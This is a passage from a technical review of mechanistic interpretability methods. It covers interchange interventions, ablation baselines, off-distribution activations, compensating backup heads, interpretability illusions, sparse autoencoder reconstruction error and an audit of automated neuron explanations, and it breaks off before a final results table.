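An interchange intervention is a stricter test than ablation, because the explanation must predict a particular new answer. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of text pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer. The two accounts of the periods neuron predict different answers. If the neuron prepares capital letters, replacing its activation at a comma with its activation at a period should make the network capitalise the next word. If it counts sentences, replacing its activation at one of three periods with its activation at a comma should make the network report two sentences instead of three.

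Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the same idea to a hypothesis about a whole network. The researcher states which component computes what, and the method then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies this should be harmless. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number in the input exceeds 3, and that component C doesn't matter. A's activation on an input that begins with 5 should then be interchangeable with its activation on one that begins with 8, and C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output to the input, choosing a random allowed replacement at each step. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

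To test an explanation of a single unit, a researcher can swap the unit's activations among tokens for which the simulator predicts the same value. For the unit in the worked example, with a threshold of 0.5, these swaps put 16% of tokens on the wrong side of the threshold, compared with 18% when activations are swapped at random among all tokens. The explanation therefore prevents only about 9% of the errors that random swapping causes, which is close to its ablation score.

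If later layers ignore a unit, any explanation of it passes a scrubbing test, so the researcher also has to show that swaps the explanation forbids damage the network's performance. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. The method checks only which inputs the explanation treats alike, so it cannot distinguish "fires on periods" from "fires on everything except periods".

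Steering, the usual test of an output claim, measures both the size and the direction of an effect. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) raised the activations of 116 SAE latents in GPT-2 Small while the model processed film reviews. They measured the change in the next-word score of "wonderful" relative to that of "awful", then checked whether methods that don't intervene on the language model could predict the changes. The weights of a simple sentiment classifier, trained on the latents, had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the signed changes but only 0.10 with their sizes. For SHAP, a standard method of dividing a prediction among its inputs, the figures were −0.05 and 0.26. Knowing that a latent affects the output therefore helps little in predicting the direction of the effect.

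### Choosing a replacement value

To remove a unit's information, an experimenter has to replace the unit's value with another, and the result can depend heavily on the replacement. For the worked example, the table gives the same explanation's ablation score with three different baselines in the denominator, first at a threshold of 0.5 and then at 0.15.

| Baseline in the denominator | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.15 |
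|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean activation (0.19) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Activation from a random other token | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The simulation is wrong on the same 9% of tokens throughout. But with the lower threshold, the mean activation lies on the "firing" side, so mean ablation is wrong on 90% of tokens and makes the simulation look good by comparison. The choice of baseline affects comparisons between units, but it can't change which of two explanations of the same unit scores higher, because both scores have the same denominator.

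Redwood Research argues that the right replacement value for an activation depends on the claim being tested. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no relevant information about the particular input. The network may still rely on the activations' usual average and spread. Resampling replaces the activation with one from another random input, which preserves the average and spread and removes only the information about the original input. Zero and mean ablation also remove the spread, so they test a slightly different network.

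A participant in the forum discussion *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation* objects that resampling biases the model towards a particular corrupted output. If the replacement comes from a text about Rome, it may push the model towards "Rome" as well as removing "Paris". Averaging over many replacements reduces the problem. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead proposes replacing the value with the constant that harms the model's performance least, so any remaining harm must come from the lost information rather than a poor choice of constant. The paper reports that this method is better than earlier ones at finding the components involved in recalling facts.

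Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these choices on one scale. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and they paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta=a'-a$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

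$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the other statement. Suppose an experimenter sets the neuron to zero. If its activation is 3 on the current statement and −3 on the other, the dose is 0 and the ablation removes the signal, as intended. If the activations are 3 and 1, the dose is −2. If they are 3 and 2, the dose is −5, so the ablation reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but it can be far off for individual pairs.

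Ahmad and colleagues' remedy is to choose the dose for each pair. This works for concepts with clear opposites, such as true and false. An explanation such as "fires on years" has no natural counterpart text, so the experimenter would have to decide what to compare a year with.

### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can also create a combination of activations that no text produces, and the network's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that a network's natural activations, plotted for two neurons, fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking one neuron's value from the rightmost point and the other's from the topmost point gives a combination at distance $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, which is outside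 the disc even though each value occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that combining values in this way can always produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

They also construct a small network in which such an intervention gives a false confirmation. The network receives four numbers $h_1,\dots,h_4$ and answers "A" if the sum of three hidden neurons is positive. One of these neurons computes $\max(0,\,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$, which is zero on every natural input. An experimenter adds the average difference between class A and class B, $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$, to the class B input $(0,0,1,0)$. This neuron's activation becomes 0.5 while the other two stay at zero, so the network gives the expected answer, "A", because of a neuron that plays no part in its answers on natural inputs.

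The danger is greatest in steering, because experimenters often use activations well outside the normal range. Grant and colleagues cite work that multiplied activations by as much as 15. Xie and Al-Moubayed tried four steering strengths and chose the smallest that had a clear effect without pushing too many of the model's predictions to near certainty.

An unnatural activation isn't always a problem, because the unnatural part may have no effect on later layers and so none on the output. Grant and colleagues say that the harm depends on the claim, because an activation that doesn't undermine a claim about the final answer may still mislead about the steps in between. An intervention can also appear harmless in the contexts tested but change the answer in others, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their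 natural distribution and repeating it in different contexts.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty for unnatural activations to the training that researchers use to find directions. In an artificial task, the penalty cut the distance between intervened and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while about 99.9% of the interventions still gave the predicted answer. They claim only that the method reduces risk, because even a small departure from the natural distribution can activate a hidden pathway.

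*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that grade other models' answers, automatically checks for this problem. It flags activations more than two standard deviations from a component's usual values, and treats the patch's effect as likely false if the patch also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. This check is poorly suited to units that fire rarely. In the worked example, the activations of 10 occur naturally but are 9.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the check would flag the unit's ordinary behaviour.

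### Components that compensate

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, ablation can make an important component look unimportant because other components compensate for its loss. The standard example is indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed someone a drink, and has to supply the missing name. Three attention heads copy the correct name, Mary, to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three changes the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations' effects.

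Gong and colleagues find such backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the three main heads. They then rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. This ranking placed a random backup head above a random non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. But the researcher must already know the main heads, so someone who ablates a single unit without knowing the rest of the circuit may still miss its backups.

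Components can compensate for an ablation by starting to help or by no longer interfering. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small open language model. These heads retrieve information from earlier text. As more were removed, the net contribution of the backup heads grew, and the heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until the suppression had almost disappeared.

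Ahmad and colleagues doubt that anything is switching on. In their true-or-false task, they varied the dose on the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict and measured the contribution of later components at each dose. Within the normal range, it followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of 0, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the main neurons. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict more strongly when the main signal is stronger. Removing the signal only reduces this opposition. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The fitted lines predicted the contributions at doses left out of the fit with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

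This evidence comes mostly from one task, and the researchers had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. But they also found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in the task with Mary and John. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A component that contributes 1 on its own and has a slope of −1 contributes nothing at the signal's normal dose of 1, so it looks dormant. When an experimenter removes the signal, the component's contribution rises to 1, although its response to the signal never changes.

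When later components compensate for an ablated unit, ablation still correctly measures the effect of deleting the unit, which is what someone editing the network needs to know. But it underestimates what the unit contributes while the network is intact. Compensation affects the ablation score less, because if later components cancel a fixed share of any change in the unit, the numerator and denominator shrink by about the same factor. Compensation distorts the score only when those components respond disproportionately to large or small changes, and Ahmad and colleagues found a nearly proportional response within the normal range.

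### Patching a learned direction

Makelov and colleagues showed that an interchange intervention can succeed on the wrong unit. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden neurons with activations $(x,0,x)$, and its output is $0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$. Only the third neuron passes the input to the output. The first follows the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

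Now take the direction that gives equal weight to the first two neurons, and transplant its activation from an input $x'$. The hidden activations become

$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right)$$

and the output is $2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2}+x=x'$. The intervention works perfectly, as if this direction carried the input. In fact, the first neuron supplied information that the network doesn't use, and the transplant converted it into activity in a neuron that the network normally leaves silent.

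Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that transplanting the activation along it has the desired effect on the output. They chose sentences that differed in the order of the two names and measured how much each transplant reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference on average.

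| What the experimenter transplants | Neurons of layer 8 | Combined signal after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Transplanting every neuron in layer 8 slightly helped the model, yet one direction within the layer seemed to carry almost half of the preference. Most of this effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that does not affect the layer's output. A direction in the combined signal that the layers pass on kept its effect, and they regard it as a faithful representation of name order.

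Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a direction the network uses will often overlap with directions its outgoing weights don't pass on, so the test would reject good explanations too. When they removed the disconnected part of the third neuron's direction in the copying network and transplanted the rest from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

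That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at less than unit length. Makelov and colleagues' definition of a transplant requires a length of 1, which makes the output 5. But the misleading direction then gives 5 as well, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result, which is that the learned direction in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter a great deal without changing the answer by itself.

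*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) focuses on how researchers find the direction. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of transplanting a direction and transplanting the rest of the layer add up to the effect of transplanting the whole layer. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than its layer only if the rest of the layer counteracts it. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the rest of layer 8 would have an effect of about −55%. Distributed alignment search normally rewards larger effects, so it tends to select directions whose effects exceed that of the whole layer.

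In one small model, a direction trained for the largest possible effect had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess across fourteen models by changing only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of replacing the input. They recommend reporting the effect of transplanting the whole layer alongside that of any learned direction. This comparison can't determine whether a direction is faithful, because even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept had a larger effect than the whole signal (140.7% versus 123.6%).

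Most units with automated explanations are neurons or SAE latents, which nobody selected for their effect on the output, so the training objective can't inflate their effects. Such a unit could still have a larger effect than its whole layer if the rest of the layer counteracts it, and transplanting the whole layer would reveal that too.

### Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

Intervening on a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more complicated because the latent is not part of the original network. Xie and Al-Moubayed encode a layer's activations, set one latent to zero, decode the result and pass it back into the network. The decoded activations differ from the originals even without an edit, so part of any change in the output comes from reconstruction error. Grant and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions lay measurably outside the natural distribution. To account for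 reconstruction error, Xie and Al-Moubayed compare each edited run with one that encodes and decodes without an edit.

This comparison removes the direct contribution of the error, but it measures the latent's effect in a slightly different network. An alternative is to keep the original activations $x$ and subtract only the latent's share. If the latent has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, ablating it in this way gives

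$$x - f_i\,d_i$$

Subtracting a latent's contribution from the original activations would have the same effect as removing it from the reconstruction if later layers were linear. When they are nonlinear, the effects can differ. Suppose a later neuron fires when the signal along $d_i$ exceeds 1. The signal is 1.3 in the original activations and 0.9 in the reconstruction, and the latent contributes 0.5. Subtracting that contribution from the original activations lowers the signal to 0.8 and switches the neuron off. In the reconstruction, the neuron is already off, so the ablation appears to do nothing.

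Keeping the original activations solves this problem but also keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. If this reconstruction error also carries information about periods, the network can still use that information after the experimenter ablates the latent explained as "periods". The ablation then measures how much the network depends on that latent, which may be much less than how much it depends on information about periods.

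## An audit of high-scoring neuron explanations

Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons are as good as their scores suggest. They examined which strings make a neuron fire. They also swapped activations between texts to see whether the network's answers changed as they would if the neurons carried the explained concept. The explanations did poorly on both tests, but the swap results are harder to interpret.

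### Which strings make a neuron fire

Huang and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for example, stands for "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and any other way of referring to those years. The explanation is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no other string.

The researchers drew 300 explanations at random from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence using each. To find cases where the neuron activates but the explanation doesn't apply, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the explanation. They then checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and discarded the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

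Average precision was 0.64, which means a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fit its explanation. Recall was 0.50, so the explanations covered only half of the firings. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations therefore contain information about what activates the neurons, but less than a correlation of 0.8 suggests.

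Some of the errors follow a pattern. A neuron explained as "days of the week" tended not to fire on weekdays unless they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on words such as "drastic" and "major". Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations that missed some of their neuron's firings, and at least six of these had missed antonyms. In most cases the missed strings were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

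Part of the gap between the correlation scores and the audit's results comes from weak activations. The audit counts any activation above zero as a firing, while correlation gives most weight to the strongest ones. In the earlier example, where the explanation covers only a unit's strongest activations, the correlation is 0.96, but recall by the audit's definition is 0.10.

The neurons did not fire at all on more than a third of the strings that fit the explanation, so weak activations can't explain the low precision. The choice of test strings may have contributed. A list of 20 colour words gives "magenta" the same weight as "red", so a neuron that fires only on common colours would do worse in the audit than on ordinary text.

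The explanations are also vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and a reader can't tell whether the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues discarded ambiguous sentences, so their error rates apply only to strings on which an explanation makes a clear prediction. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

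### A perfect score for a half-wrong explanation

Huang and colleagues also show how an explanation with a precision of 0.50 can get a perfect score. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and that its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Only five of the ten texts behind a published score are random. If a share $n$ of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

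$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If "2001" occurs in 0.1% of texts, the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, a simulator that follows the explanation faithfully makes no mistakes. The researcher would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of including even one counterexample. The audit finds the error easily because half of its test strings would be "2001". (The calculation leaves out the top-activating texts, some of which might mention 2001 as well as 2000, so the true chance of catching the error is somewhat higher.)

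This explains how an explanation can have a high score but low precision. It doesn't explain the low recall, because top-activating texts do show strong firings that an explanation misses. The missed firings were probably weaker ones, which those texts seldom include.

Among the 300 explanations, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the published score. This is weak evidence against the published score, because the audit included only explanations that scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range shrinks a correlation. If the two measures were normally distributed over all neurons with a correlation of 0.7, their correlation among the top 0.6% would be about 0.27. A narrow range doesn't turn a positive correlation negative, but if the true correlation were zero, a sample of 300 explanations would give one at least this far from zero about 8% of the time. The result suggests that an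 explanation with a score of 0.95 is no more accurate than one with 0.8, but it doesn't show whether either is more accurate than one with 0.2.

### Swapping activations between texts

Huang and colleagues tested mediation with interchange interventions. They grouped similar explanations under six concepts, which together cover about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total. They used two tasks per concept because neurons with the same explanation may do different jobs, such as detecting a number and comparing two numbers.

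| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting miles to kilometres; comparing two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Forming the past tense; distinguishing transitive from intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | Naming a country's capital; naming a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choosing "he" or "she"; recalling a person's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choosing the right tense; naming the next day |
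| Plural endings | 0.1% | Matching a verb to its noun; matching a pronoun to its noun |

For each task, they confirmed that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer for at least 30 different strings, and then they formed 256 pairs of texts. For example, if one text is "The capital of Canada is" and the other is "The capital of Italy is", a successful swap makes the network complete the text about Canada with "Rome".

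Huang and colleagues ranked neurons in three ways and measured interchange intervention accuracy for whole groups of them, from the top 1% of each ranking up to 100%. The first ranking started with neurons that had high-scoring explanations about the concept. The second started with neurons that were most active on the concept's tokens and least active on the other tokens in the test texts. The third was random.

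On most tasks, neurons ranked by explanation score did about as well as random ones. They did better only on tasks about numbers, and even there they did far worse than neurons ranked by their activity on the concept's tokens. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone who used the explanations to choose neurons for editing might as well choose at random.

The test puts explanations of rarer concepts at a disadvantage. Only 0.1% of all explanations are about plural endings, so in a typical layer even the top 1% of neurons would mostly have other explanations, and a result close to random is unsurprising. This objection doesn't apply to verbs and locations, which have enough explanations to fill the smallest groups.

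### Direct correlation did better

The ranking by activity on the concept's tokens is also correlational, since it uses only recorded activations. Yet in the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The audit is therefore poor evidence for the general claim that correlations with inputs reveal nothing about causal role. The fault may lie in GPT-4's explanations, in its simulations, or in how the published scores sample texts.

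The direct ranking also measures every neuron against the same concept, while each published score measures a neuron against its own explanation. A neuron explained as "two-digit numbers in prices" could score 0.9 and be of little use for converting miles, while a neuron that responds to all numbers could score 0.5 because GPT-4 described it badly. Sorting these two neurons by explanation score would put them in the wrong order for this task, even if both scores were accurate.

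The direct ranking also had an advantage because the researchers computed it on the test texts themselves. A fairer comparison would rank neurons by their correlation with the concept on separate, ordinary text, then use that ranking to choose neurons for the swaps. If those neurons still did much better than the ones with high explanation scores, the problem would be in the explanations or the simulator. If they no longer did better, the direct ranking's original success would have come from using the test texts.

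### Encoded and used information

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) is Huang and colleagues' source for the distinction between information that neurons encode and information that the network uses. The paper studied M-BERT, a multilingual language model that represents each word in each layer by 768 numbers, one per neuron. It compared three ways of ranking the neurons by their relevance to a grammatical property such as tense or gender.

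Two of the rankings come from probes, which are classifiers trained to predict the property from the activations. One probe is linear, and the other assumes that each neuron's activations follow a normal distribution. The third ranking, Probeless, uses no classifier and sorts neurons by how much their average activation differs between, for example, masculine and feminine words.

The normal-distribution probe generally predicted the properties most accurately, although partly by memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the activations of the top-ranked neurons towards their average for the opposite value of the property. If the network uses these neurons for tense, "makes" should become "made", not another word. For Spanish gender in layer 12, shifting 110 neurons from the normal-distribution ranking changed the gender and kept the word in 16% of cases. Shifting only 60 neurons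 from the Probeless ranking did so in 35% of cases. The most accurate probe's ranking was therefore worse at finding neurons that the network uses.

Probeless is as correlational as the other two rankings, so this result resembles the audit's finding that a simple statistic on true activations did better than a score that depends on another model. But the experiment is biased towards Probeless, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference in averages that Probeless uses to rank neurons.

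The choice of intervention mattered even more than the choice of ranking. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 produced the same word with a different gender in 37% of cases. Setting the same neurons to zero never did this, and it caused errors in only 1% of cases. For most languages and properties, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could be set to zero without affecting the output. A researcher who had only tried setting neurons to zero would have concluded that the network does not use these 50 neurons for gender.

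*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a study of attention heads, also computes both kinds of ranking. One is based on how much a neuron's activation reveals about the type of text, the other on how much setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability of the right answer, and the two rankings can differ.

### Is mediation too much to ask?

A defender of the score can reply that OpenAI's explanations are claims about inputs, not about mediation. The design of the swaps strengthens this reply. Huang and colleagues filled both texts of a pair with strings that fit the explanation, so a swap replaces one country with another or one number with another. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every country name and 0 on everything else. The explanation "names of countries" is perfect, but swapping the neuron's activation between "Canada" and "Italy" replaces 5 with 5 and changes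 nothing. Neurons can pass the test only if they encode which country the text mentions, and "names of countries" doesn't imply that they do.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons of roughly this kind in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the selected neurons their activations from other capital questions, an interchange intervention, also had almost no effect, because those activations hardly varied: their typical size was 2.53, and they differed from their average over other questions by only about 0.12. The model depends on these neurons to answer well, but they seem to carry no information about the particular country,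 so an interchange intervention alone would not have revealed their importance.

The other common reply is that single neurons are the wrong units, and Huang and colleagues agree. They found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the network's behaviour in the expected way. Accuracy rose as they swapped more neurons, but in the middle and later layers they saw an effect only when they swapped neurons in several consecutive layers. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for most of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons.

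Their test of which strings activate the neurons also suggests that information is spread across a layer. They trained a probe to predict whether a string fits an explanation, using a weighted sum of several neurons' activations. They chose these neurons either at random or because their explanations were the most similar to the one being tested.

| Neurons in the probe | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons with similar explanations |
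|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Explanations help considerably when choosing a single neuron to use. But randomly chosen sets of 16 neurons do almost as well as sets chosen by explanation, which means much of the information about a concept is available from neurons whose explanations don't mention it.

Yavuz's later experiments show that much smaller groups can sometimes change an answer. They used questions with an intermediate step, such as one about the Eiffel Tower where the model must identify France before answering "Paris". Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question that asks only for the intermediate answer. In 28 of 32 cases, across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France"). Randomly chosen neurons never had this effect. In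 8 of the 28 cases, a single neuron was enough.

These results qualify the audit's pessimistic conclusion about small groups of neurons, but they don't support the explanation score, because Yavuz chose the neurons by their effect on the question under test. Part of the effect may also come from disruption, since activations from unrelated questions, which contained nothing about France, also substantially reduced the right answer's lead.

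### Selectivity and ablation in image models

Researchers who study image classifiers have had a similar debate since 2018, but about importance instead of mediation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They measured this with a selectivity index,

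$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Like a correlation score, the index depends only on inputs and activations.

A unit's selectivity did not reliably predict how much the network's performance fell when the researchers set that unit to zero. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. Morcos and colleagues measured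 selectivity only for classes, and they caution that their results may not hold for other features.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed the finding but argued that overall accuracy hides what selective units do. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

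Zhou and colleagues also tested a measure closer to an explanation score, how well a unit's activations overlap with the parts of images that people have labelled with a concept. Removing units with higher overlap reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. A simple classifier given a unit's overlap with each of 1,198 concepts predicted the worst-affected of the 365 classes correctly 39% of the time. This is good evidence that a description of a unit's inputs can help predict its effects on the output. However, the units came from the last convolutional layer, where a concept such as "bed" is already closely related to the classes the network chooses between.

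In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) avoided the problem that redundant units cause for ablation by changing how networks learn, adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. Penalising selectivity improved one network's accuracy by more than 2%. In another network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Networks can therefore do without selective units, but this doesn't tell us whether a network that has them relies on them.

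The answer may depend on the stage of training and the part of the network. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed units from ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, at different points in its training. In the early and middle parts of the network, removing selective units always did less damage than removing random ones, though the damage from removing selective units was greater early in training than later. In the last part of the network, selective units mattered more than random ones throughout training. They regard the selective units that remain in the earlier parts of a trained network as leftovers from the first stages of learning. If they are right, a description of a unit can stay clear and accurate after the network has largely stopped depending on that unit.

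### Sparse autoencoder latents

Newer work on sparse autoencoders repeats parts of the audit with units that should be easier to describe. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested latents of the model Gemma 2 2B. They gave 15 texts that activate a latent to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This measure corresponds to the audit's precision.

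They also scored each latent with the interpretability test from *SAEBench* (2025). Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Human raters looked at texts on which latents had failed to fire and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples, so GPT-4.1-mini did not cause most of the failures.

Most high-scoring latents thus did well, whereas GPT-2 XL neurons had an average precision of 0.64. The comparison somewhat favors the latents, because Tian and colleagues excluded those that were too rare or did not fire reliably on shortened texts, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled. They also tested new texts against examples rather than a written explanation, which might have been less accurate. Across the 2,061 latents, sensitivity and interpretability score had a weak positive correlation of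 0.24. Unlike the audit's correlation of −0.1, this one was not calculated from high-scoring units alone.

To test mediation, researchers have largely moved from single neurons to groups of units. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a thing from its others. Suppose the network reads "Paris is in the continent of" and the experimenter replaces the activations of the units for "continent" with their activations on a text about Tokyo. The network should now answer "Asia", but with the same replacement it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". *SAEBench* applies this test to SAE latents.

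*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes RAVEL in a larger benchmark. The table gives the paper's interchange intervention accuracy on Gemma 2 2B for three city attributes, as percentages averaged over layers.

| Units that the experimenter transplants | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75 | 57 | 62 |
| Selected entries of the layer's list of activations | 66 | 53 | 54 |
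| Selected SAE latents | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| The whole list | 48 | 49 | 45 |

SAE latents did no better than plain entries of the list, and the pattern was the same for Llama 3.1 8B. Distributed alignment search did best, but it trains its directions on such transplants. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the benchmark, methods that can also learn non-linear combinations of activations brought substantial further improvements.

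These results make it less likely that the audit's swaps failed only because neurons are the wrong units, since SAE latents have no advantage here. But Mueller and colleagues trained the selection of latents to pass the test, rather than choosing latents by their explanations. Comparing explanation scores, direct correlation and random choice for latents, as the audit did for neurons, would need a separate experiment, which could use the benchmark's pairs of texts.

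## When a good description of inputs misleads about outputs

Steering is a more lenient test of an explanation than Huang and colleagues' swaps. If raising a unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept in the explanation, the explanation is a useful guide to the unit's effect, even if the unit doesn't distinguish one country from another. Several groups have steered with sparse autoencoder latents and found many whose explanations describe their inputs well but their effects poorly.

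### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compares the standard descriptions, made from a unit's top-activating texts, with two kinds that start from the unit's effect. In vocabulary projection, the researchers take the direction $v$ that the unit adds to the network's activations when it fires. They multiply it by $W_U$, the matrix that the network uses to turn its final list of activations into a score for every token:

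$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the network applies just before this step. In vocabulary projection, the explainer then receives the tokens with the highest and lowest values in $w$. In the token-change method, the researchers hold the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts and give the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Only this method intervenes on the network. Vocabulary projection ignores what later layers do to the signal, so it estimates the unit's effect rather than measuring it.

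The researchers used the input and output tests that *SAEExplainer* later adopted. A description would pass the output test a third of the time by chance, because the judge chooses among three sets of texts. A wrong description of a latent usually fails the input test, because the latent stays at zero both on the texts written to fit the description and on the neutral ones. The pass rates of the two tests are therefore not comparable.

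Output-based descriptions had their clearest advantage for residual stream latents in Gemma 2 2B. The residual stream is the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. Descriptions from activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token change. The table gives pass rates for three other groups of latents, in percent, with margins of error of up to three points. MLP latents come from autoencoders trained on the output of the sublayers that contain the neurons.

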